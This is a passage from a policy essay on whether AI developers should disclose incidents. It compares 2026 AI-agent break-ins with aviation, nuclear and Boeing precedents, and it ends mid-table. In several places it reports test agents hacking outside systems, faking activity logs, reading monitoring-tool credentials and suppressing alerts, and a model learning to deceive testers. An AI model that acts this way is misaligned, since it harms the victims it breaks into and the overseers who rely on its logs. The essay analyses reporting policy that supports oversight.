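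For a company deciding whether to report its next discovery, the reported request belongs in D, the burdens that follow disclosure whatever the fine. This is true even though the request wasn't a punishment and the agency had an obvious reason to keep such weaknesses from spreading. A research team that expects a phone call asking it to stop may prefer to finish the work before telling the government.

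In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, staying silent wouldn't keep them secret for long.

### Did candor bring punishment?

The developers' experiences after these cases differed a lot.

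| Case | Who made it public | What followed for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's mining agent | The developer, in a research paper | Press coverage months later, no known penalty |
| Hugging Face breach | The victim, then the developer | Demands from 15 states, investigations and a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | The developer | Press coverage, no known penalty |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and unnamed insiders | Criticism for staying silent, questions from the EU and Congress |
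| Cryptographic weaknesses | The developers told the government, and the press told the public | A reported request to pause the research |

OpenAI fared by far the worst. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

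The lawsuit relies on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and an order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests might cost far more than the penalties.

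A lawyer advising another developer would notice that some of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI came from material the company had published voluntarily. As Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. No use restriction like the one protecting pilots' reports to NASA prevented the state from citing them.

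OpenAI's spokesman complained that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Their own list of unanswered questions about the breach is an example, since nobody could have drawn up such a list for a developer that had admitted nothing.

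This is a good argument, but the events of 2026 only partly support it. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by staying silent. The state's case is largely about what OpenAI did and what it allegedly left out. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed three break-ins, two of which the victims had missed, and no state appears to have sued it. That may be only because its cases were smaller than an attack by some 700 agents on a major platform.

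OpenAI's silence about the wiki didn't spare it either. The secret came out a few weeks after officials reportedly learned of it, and the company then had to answer for the silence as well as the agents. But the table can't show whether silence always fails, because it leaves out any incident that a developer successfully hid.

### What victims and volunteers can see

Victims caught the largest breach of the year, but they don't reliably notice break-ins. In Anthropic's cases, one of the three companies that an agent broke into noticed, though three is a tiny sample. If every company had that one-in-three chance of noticing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three would notice is about 70%. A victim that notices must then work out who was responsible. The German moderator evidently noticed the strange edits, and Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an AI agent,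 but neither publicly traced the agents to OpenAI.

A victim may have its own duty to disclose an attack, which can bring it to light even if the AI developer says nothing. State laws cover stolen personal data. Merken and Scarcella explain that federal rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These duties depend on the type of data or the size of the loss, however, so they wouldn't help much with a hijacked wiki.

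Volunteers don't need the developer's permission, and they found the wiki and a dozen other sites in a couple of weeks. But they can only follow agents that leave traces on the open web. They can't see an agent that stays inside the developer's network or uses a private account on someone else's service. According to O'Melveny, California lets the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so volunteers can officially report any finding that meets the law's narrow definition.

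Outsiders can spot a missing document by comparing what a company has published with what it promised to publish, but they have no comparable way to detect an incident that nobody has mentioned. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

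### Employees, and the law that protects some of them

The volunteers could show that the agents on the wiki were probably OpenAI's, but only insiders could say that officials had known for weeks. Employees are also the people most likely to know about near misses and dangerous findings that no one outside the company sees.

An incident can be likely to leak even if each person who knows about it is unlikely to talk. If 20 people know and each has a 5% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five people, it is 23%. These figures assume that employees act independently, but in practice one person's dismissal can deter the others from talking. A company can also reduce the chance of a leak by telling fewer people, though it may then leave out engineers who could have fixed the problem.

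California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If a fired employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. California's public records law doesn't apply to employees' reports, so journalists can't use it to request them.

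The protection has serious gaps:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or a salesperson who comes across an alarming log doesn't qualify.
- "Catastrophic risk" has the same high threshold as elsewhere in the act, so a worrying but smaller danger may not count.
- It doesn't cover telling a reporter or an outside researcher.

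The people who told Reuters about the wiki would therefore probably have had no protection under SB 53, whatever their jobs. A broader California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. But a narrow reporting rule limits that protection too, because an employee will struggle to argue that a company broke the law by keeping quiet about a hack if the state's own officials think the company had no duty to report it.

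Europe's rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. Whistleblowers still need reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach.

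### Auditors and invited evaluators

Outside evaluators can read logs that volunteers can't see, but usually on the company's terms. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, to examine the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from June 26 through July 13. That period began weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw agents misbehaving and ended six days before the company detected the suspicious activity in July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure.

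Within those limits, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They couldn't say which managers had known about the earlier alerts or why the test had continued, which is much of what a regulator deciding on a penalty would want to know.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on developers' goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can press. His criticism of this arrangement does not question the researchers' honesty. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks not being invited back, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite evaluators at all.

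Mandatory audits would remove that choice. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 originally included independent audits too, but legislators dropped them to address opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. Those audits would have started only in 2030, so they couldn't have caught anything in 2026. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

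ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without systematic verification, California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ten months later, a media report that drew on unnamed insiders revealed the wiki.

An annual audit would also miss some problems. An auditor who samples 1% of 100,000 test runs has a 1% chance of including any particular run, so the audit would very likely miss a break-in that happened only once. A problem that appeared in 300 runs would almost certainly turn up in the sample. Auditors are therefore better at finding repeated problems, such as staff ignoring alerts, than single incidents.

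### Records, and the power to demand them

Good records let a company, an auditor or a court discover an incident that everyone missed at the time. In July, Anthropic found a break-in from April only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted its test logs after 60 days, the break-in would probably have stayed unknown.

In early August, state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a demand makes later deletion very risky for a company, but it can't recover material that is already gone, and nobody can send one about an incident they have never heard of. SB 53 requires developers that publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it sets no minimum period for keeping test logs.

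Officials also need the power to see the records. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it refused to answer. California's attorney general could compel answers. The state's complaint alleges that by November OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may partly reflect different ways of counting, but if they are roughly right, the public did not know about about two thirds of the incidents until the state investigated.

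Records of what AI agents did can be unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, and others read stored secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An investigator or even an honest developer who relied on those logs alone could miss part of what happened. The logs would be more trustworthy if developers also kept a copy on a system that the agents couldn't reach.

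## Does a bargain made for pilots suit AI companies?

People who want AI companies to report their failures often cite aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes and the FAA waives many of the penalties. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's license, makes this case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once flew through a corner of busy airspace in California, thinking he had permission, because another radio call had blocked part of a controller's instruction to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA and received limited immunity. He argues that AI developers also need somewhere to admit failures without every report leading to an enforcement action, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

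A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after the break-ins of summer 2026. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see planes without a report, while an AI overseer would depend on what companies volunteered.

### Protecting the worker and protecting the company

Accascina was one person admitting his own slip. Aviation protects workers like him from the state and, in some programs, from their employers. It separately protects airlines from the state when they disclose their own violations. A law could easily grant one of these protections without the other, though people often treat them as the same.

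Nearly all the good evidence from aviation concerns workers, whose reports to NASA led to repairs that readers can trace. The FAA's disclosure program for companies has no comparable public record. In its best-known case, Southwest kept flying planes after admitting it had not inspected them.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is the best evidence that aviation companies can cooperate. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA have studied safety data together in this group since the late 1990s. The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in the team's first decade, though some of that improvement came from equipment that regulators required anyway, such as systems that warn pilots of high ground. A Gizmodo article proposes a similar group for AI, along with a button in every AI product for reporting unsafe answers to both the developer and the group.

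How much a regulator learns depends on whether the law protects workers or companies. Suppose engineers sometimes connect a test environment to the internet by accident. They admit 80% of these slips to their employer, and the employer reports 25% of those to the regulator, so the regulator learns of 20% of all slips. If a law made engineers feel safe enough to admit every slip, the regulator would still learn of only 25%. If the employer instead reported 75% of the slips it heard about, the regulator would learn of 60%, even if engineers admitted no more than before.

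NASA avoids this bottleneck by letting pilots report to it directly. An AI engineer who reported directly to the government would reveal the employer's secrets as well as a personal mistake, so they would also need whistleblower protection. Airline workers also have unions to bargain for them and help judge their reports. Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has virtually no unions.

### Who shares the danger

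AI developers may profit from risks that fall mostly on other people, unlike pilots, who may die with their passengers if they take a foolish risk.

Suppose a developer can earn $200 million by skipping some tests and launching a model two weeks early. Skipping the tests creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and the developer would have to pay $5 billion of that. Its expected loss is $50 million, so on average it gains $150 million while everyone else loses $450 million. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so few would accept a 1% chance of dying to land ten minutes early.

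The contrast between pilots, who share their passengers' risk, and AI executives is less sharp than it looks. Airline executives aren't on most of their company's flights either, and airlines still spend heavily on safety because crashes can ruin them. AI executives could also die in a large enough catastrophe. But an executive who believes that a competitor will take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

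The FAA can waive a pilot's whole penalty because the pilot still has a strong reason to fly carefully. Waiving an AI developer's whole penalty might remove much of its reason to be careful, especially where victims would struggle to sue. This supports giving companies smaller penalty reductions, or making them pay for a repair as the FAA does, but it doesn't support punishing the engineer who made the mistake.

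### Honest error and recklessness in a company

Just culture's line between honest mistakes and punishable conduct fits a person at the controls fairly well. In a company, lapses of attention happen to employees rather than to the company itself, and managers decide how many checks there are to keep a lapse from causing an accident.

Imagine that an engineer mistypes a firewall setting and a model escapes from its test environment. The engineer has made an honest error in each of these cases, but the company's conduct differs:

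- The company required a second engineer to check the setting, and that engineer missed the mistake too. This looks like an honest error by the company as well.
- The company had stopped requiring second checks to save time, as all its competitors had. This is a risky habit.
- A similar escape had happened a month earlier, and managers who understood the danger ran the test again without fixing anything. This is reckless.

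Reason's substitution test works badly for widespread risky habits. It excuses a worker if someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing. Applied to companies, it would excuse a careless developer whenever its competitors were equally careless, which could mean excusing the whole industry during a race to release models.

The judgment can be hard, as it is for OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its hacking test continue after staff had traced an alert to misbehaving agents. If managers knew that the agents might attack another company, letting the test continue was probably reckless. If they thought the agents were only cheating inside the test, continuing was closer to a risky habit.

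In a large company, the relevant facts may also be scattered. One team knows that an agent can reach the internet, another knows that it has been stealing passwords, and nobody knows both. American courts have sometimes combined such knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. That rule gives a company a reason to have its teams share what they know. But a company's lawyers would be wary of relying on a safe harbor that excluded "reckless" companies if a court could find recklessness by combining what several innocent employees knew.

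### Hiding one company among five

NASA can hide a pilot among more than 800,000 American license holders. A reader would need about 20 yes-or-no facts, each halving the remaining candidates, to identify one of them. Three such facts would be enough to identify one of five AI developers. A report that described an American company with a popular chatbot and a recent launch might identify the company without naming it.

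De-identification can't do much to protect an AI developer, but it can still protect an individual engineer, since a large developer has thousands of employees. It can also hide a hospital or bank that uses an AI system, because there are many hospitals and banks.

Companies may not need anonymity as much as people do. Wei and Heim find little research on the question, but most mandatory systems for companies let the authority know who is reporting. Anonymous reports are difficult or impossible to investigate further. A developer would probably benefit more from a rule that limited who could see its report and what they could do with it. Such a rule would still protect the developer if journalists guessed its name, because their guess wouldn't let a prosecutor use the report.

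Having few AI developers also helps, because a government could learn each one's systems in detail, which no regulator could do for 800,000 pilots.

### What controllers can see

Flores's point about air traffic control matters because a waiver is worth more to a pilot who expects to be caught. Suppose a license suspension would cost a pilot $10,000. If the pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that a controller saw the violation, the waiver is worth $2,000 on average. At a 1% chance, it is worth only $100. If most AI near misses happen where no outsider can see them, immunity from fines won't tempt many companies to report.

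However, aviation workers also report problems that controllers can't see on radar, such as a tired pilot or a missed inspection. AI developers can record far more of what happens in a test than a controller can see on a screen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts developers, who can collect comprehensive data about incidents on their own systems, with public databases, which depend on news articles and voluntary submissions. Much of the difference in visibility between aviation and AI therefore depends on who can see the developers' logs, which a law could change.

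According to Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, people can't observe or interpret critical changes inside most AI systems in real time. An agent may also take many individually harmless steps before something goes wrong, so investigators need records of its messages, its tool use and what it wrote to its memory. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify those details. Airliners, by contrast, carry recorders that store a required list of measurements. The AI Act's logs must be kept for at least six months, but a slow attack on an agent may go unrecognized for longer than that.

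### What Boeing kept from the FAA

Aircraft manufacturers resemble AI developers much more than pilots do. Both groups are small, and both know far more about their products than their regulators do. The Boeing 737 MAX is therefore a useful test of whether aviation has made companies candid.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX with little extra training, and it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

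The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots would need, believed that MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots learned that MCAS could also operate at low speeds, like those shortly after takeoff, and they didn't tell the group. The group then left MCAS out of its report on training, and the manuals for American airlines didn't explain it.

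In October 2018 and March 2019, the flight-control software MCAS reacted to faulty sensor readings and repeatedly forced down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX planes, one flown by Lion Air and one by Ethiopian Airlines. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, several American pilots complained to NASA about the MAX, including a captain who called its flight manual inadequate. NASA's reporting system for pilots was working, but in 2016 pilots couldn't have reported what only Boeing knew.

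In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted concealing information about the changes to MCAS, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). A senior Justice Department official said Boeing's employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor", The Star reported in *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021).

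Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but most of it was compensation. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) divides the sum into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The criminal penalty was about 0.3% of Boeing's 2019 revenue. Deccan Herald reported that prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the settlement.

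The only person charged was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers said he had not misled regulators, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The case against Boeing nearly ended in a conviction. In January 2024, two days before the three-year settlement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. In 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, payments to families and spending on safety. The judge doubted that this held Boeing properly to account but concluded that he couldn't prevent it. He dismissed the charge in November 2025, nine years after the technical pilots stayed silent.

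A promise to waive fines might not have made Boeing more honest in 2016, because telling the truth would still have meant paying for extra training. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model shortly before a launch is in much the same position. Boeing's eventual criminal penalty was also too small and came too late to be a convincing threat, although the grounding of the MAX cost the company about $20 billion.

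The Boeing case shows that an industry can have the world's most admired reporting system for workers and still have a manufacturer that deceives its regulator, though one case can't show how often manufacturers hide things. The FAA had also let Boeing employees carry out some checks on its behalf. Wei and Heim warn that copying the FAA's collaborative relationship with industry in AI regulation could raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

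### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example of candor between companies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it is badly run.

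Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that competitors would accept this because executives believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will cover, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

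INPO gives some of its reports on safety events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that they stay confidential. A campaign group sued to obtain them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally make public.

Peer pressure did not always work, even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made few changes until 1987, when the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down.

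Membership did not guarantee honesty either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The operator had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection, and in 2006 it admitted that its employees had misled the regulator. It paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. So the nuclear industry's candor depended on its companies' shared interest in avoiding accidents and on a regulator that could close a plant, and sometimes the two together were not enough to keep a company honest.

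### Do AI developers have a common interest?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a group of researchers wrote to advise the state's governor, suggests that reporting works better for risks that the reporters share an interest in reducing. Whether AI developers share such an interest probably depends on the size of the accident.

Suppose five developers each have revenue of $50 billion a year. One has an accident, frightened customers leave the market, and every developer's revenue falls by 10%, to $45 billion. The company at fault then loses half of its remaining customers to the other four, which gain about $5.6 billion each and end up with slightly more revenue than before the accident. If the accident is bad enough to shrink the market by 30%, and the company at fault again loses half of its remaining customers to the other four,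 each of them ends up with about $10.6 billion less than before.

The developers in this example would want to help each other prevent a disaster but might quietly welcome a rival's smaller embarrassment. The nuclear companies had less reason to welcome one, since most of them were regional monopolies in the 1980s and couldn't take each other's customers. AI developers are more likely to cooperate over stolen models, or models that help people make biological weapons, than over rushed tests or chatbots that lonely users can't stop talking to.

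Wei and Heim also note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need to learn from an incident. A utility can explain how a valve failed without revealing trade secrets, but a developer that explains why a model learned to deceive its testers may have to reveal how it trained the model.

Developers sometimes learn from each other's disclosures. For example, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its old tests. But Anthropic acted after a breach had become public, whereas nuclear executives hear about each other's weaknesses before an accident, some of them from inspectors who work for a competitor.

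Wei and Heim's other main doubt is whether AI companies would support a reporting system like the one for pilots. They say that the FAA involved the aviation industry early when it designed that system, but that some railroads joined a similar one and later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might also leave a voluntary system if doing so had no consequences for them.

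### Separating reports from liability in Europe

Michael Chatzipanagiotis applies aviation rules to the AI Act in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (*International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, 2026). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), he argues that Europe should separate reporting from liability and set up independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that when one body has several of these roles, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

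The AI Act has a different purpose from Europe's no-blame aviation regulation. The European Commission lists accountability among the aims of the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, along with early detection, quick action and public trust. Its draft guidance on that duty doesn't cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers build (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has published a separate form for those models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it isn't a promise to reduce a fine or keep the report out of an investigation.

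Victims can still be compensated when reporting is separated from liability. Under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs most international flights, an airline must compensate injured passengers up to a set limit even if it did nothing wrong, so they can collect that money without an admission of fault. American law bars the NTSB's accident reports from damages suits, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. People harmed by an AI system usually have to prove that it was defective or that someone was negligent. If a law also kept the developer's report from them, some would lose their best evidence. A government that copied aviation's protection for reports would therefore need to consider copying its compensation rules too.

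Independent investigation seems easier to transfer to AI. Wei and Heim point out that the NTSB can't regulate anyone and lets outside experts and affected companies take part in its investigations, which makes companies more willing to cooperate because they get access to the information. This approach could work even with only five developers, since an investigator of AI accidents wouldn't have to hide which company it was investigating. It would need broader expertise than the NTSB, because the same model might cause one accident in a hospital and another in a bank. It would also need someone to report accidents to it, because they can be less obvious than plane crashes.

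## How can a regime punish misconduct and still hear about near misses?

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The developer's published safety rules require two engineers to check the network settings before each test, but the team has dropped the second check to save time. An engineer leaves an internet connection open, and the agent uses it to break into a payroll company's server. The agent is about to open a folder of employees' bank details when the test ends on schedule. The payroll company doesn't notice the break-in.

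Regulators need to hear about that near miss, but they also have good reason to punish the developer for dropping the check. Several groups have proposed rules for cases like this but disagree about how much to require and how much to forgive.

### The proposals for AI

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI made one of the broadest proposals. It would require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing or internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan repairs, and the whole industry would learn the lessons. Kara also wants governments to try out safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports.

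The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its members' agreement allows a company to use information shared by another member only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. That restriction binds the other members, but not regulators or courts.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers who join a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in good faith. The authority would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to collect a fine from a company that might be bankrupt by then. But the developer has less to lose after each repayment. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million and gets back $10 million a year, and concealment has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. The risk of losing the deposit would outweigh about $11 million in other costs of disclosure in the first year,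 but only $1.1 million in the tenth. A developer that expects to have something to hide also wouldn't join. For a mandatory system, Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors from liability, along with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, along with certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable:

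- The member tells the affected organization as soon as possible.
- It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- It publishes the preliminary facts within 30 days, when appropriate.
- It describes its repairs within 90 days.

A developer would still have to report the break-in even if it thought its agent was in a simulation. Members would also keep records of the agent's prompts, its actions and the credentials it used.

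SAFE sets deadlines but does not provide a safe harbor. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way to learn rather than to blame, but says it respects existing legal obligations. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out in its newsletter *flight recorders without immunity* that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members preserve.

SAFE also remains a proposal. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, took over the alliance from Nvidia about a month after its launch. In September, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) still called SAFE a proposed framework, and the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have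 adopted it since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the alliance published the draft, so SAFE might not have covered the incidents that prompted it.

The table adds the AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill that Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Proposal | Near misses | Protection for the company | Pressure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Mandatory | Trial safe harbors | Legal duty |
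| Frontier Model Forum | Mostly voluntary | Limits on how members use shared information | Trust among members |
| Kolt and colleagues | Included in either a voluntary or a mandatory system | Anonymity toward other developers, or a liability safe harbor | Refundable deposit, or legal sanctions |
| SAFE | Members must report some | Confidential handling only | Deadlines for members |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Mandatory if only luck prevented serious harm | Courts and regulators mostly can't use the report | Up to $2 million a day |

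### Who should receive the reports?

Developers could report to an agency that can fine them, as in Illinois; to an office with no power to punish, such as NASA in aviation; or to an industry body such as SAFE. An office without powers may learn more, but it can't make the developer fix its network, so it must be able to warn an agency that can. The same limits on using the report must apply to that agency. Moran's bill includes such a rule for reports that the Commerce Department passes on.

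An office can also lose its neutrality when legislators give it a second job. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect voluntary, confidential reports. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of danger, so the payroll break-in could count even though nobody was hurt. NIST would also link all reports of the same event, which would help if the developer and the payroll company each knew only part of what happened.

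The Federation of American Scientists suggested NIST as the likely home for a voluntary reporting hub. NIST seems a natural choice because it mainly sets standards. But developers might hesitate to confide in it if Warner's bill became law, because NIST's director would then have to notify the Attorney General when a developer releases a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it.

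Reports can come from others besides developers. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that governments, businesses and other AI users share reports of serious failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*. Finland and Norway then promised expert talks but set no timetable and didn't say that anyone had accepted the plan.

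### Which near misses should be mandatory?

Kara and the Forum disagree most on this point. The Forum mainly worries that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones.

Penalties for failing to report can produce too many reports, as has happened in banking. American financial institutions must report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The authorities can punish a bank for missing a criminal's payment but rarely punish one for reporting an innocent payment, so cautious banks report innocent payments too. In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts described this as a problem of "crying wolf", in which higher fines for failing to report can leave investigators with less useful information. A large penalty for concealment by AI developers could have the same effect.

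But a duty to report harmless events can work if it lists the specific events to report. For decades, American nuclear plants have had to call their regulator, the NRC, within hours of specified events, such as certain automatic shutdowns, whether or not anyone was in danger. The NRC can fine the plants, but for minor violations it has generally settled for a record of the problem if the plant corrected it and had not broken the rule willfully. Unlike AI developers, the plants also have the regulator's own inspectors on site, so an operator that hid a shutdown would probably get caught.

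Moran's bill limits the number of reports differently. A developer must report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or someone outside the company, prevented it. It need not report if its own safeguards worked. This focuses attention on failed safeguards, but a company's lawyers could credit some safeguard for almost any near miss.

The test ended in time only by luck, but the payroll break-in might still not count as a near miss under the bill, because the danger must be to national security or public safety. A separate clause covers models that try to get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access. It exempts such behavior in tests designed to elicit it, unless the behavior indicates what the model would do in ordinary use. The developer would probably have to report the break-in under that clause.

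The bill would also require developers to report any finding that a model could seriously help with attacks on widely used digital infrastructure, even if no attack had occurred. The weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found would probably have qualified.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favors combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. This combination seems the best answer to the Forum's worry. The mandatory list could be short and concrete: an agent reaching an outside system without permission, the theft of a model's weights, or a model tampering with its monitoring. Developers could send less serious near misses in a batch every quarter, with no penalty for leaving out a doubtful one. If five developers each sent 500 near misses a quarter, the office would receive 10,000 a year, fewer than NASA receives in a typical month.

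### How far should fines fall and rise?

American judges already use a scale that rewards honesty and punishes obstruction when they sentence companies for crimes. Suppose the base fine is $10 million. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company starts with a culpability score of 5, which gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. (Other adjustments can move the score, but this example ignores them.)

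- If the company reported the crime promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility, its score falls to 0 and the range to $0.5–2 million.
- If it obstructed the investigation, its score rises to 8 and the range to $16–32 million.

The guidelines apply only after a conviction, and keeping quiet doesn't by itself count as obstruction, so an AI law would need its own penalty for failing to report.

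Such a scale might work like this for the payroll break-in. Dropping the second check saved the developer $2 million, which it must always give back, as under the EPA's Audit Policy. The punitive part of the fine is $40 million. If the developer reports within 72 hours, the regulator cuts the punitive part by 75%, leaving a total fine of $12 million. If it hides the break-in, it owes the full $42 million plus a concealment penalty of $100 million (0.5% of its annual revenue).

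The table compares this scale with weaker versions, assuming the other costs of disclosure are $30 million and the chance of discovery is 0.3. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

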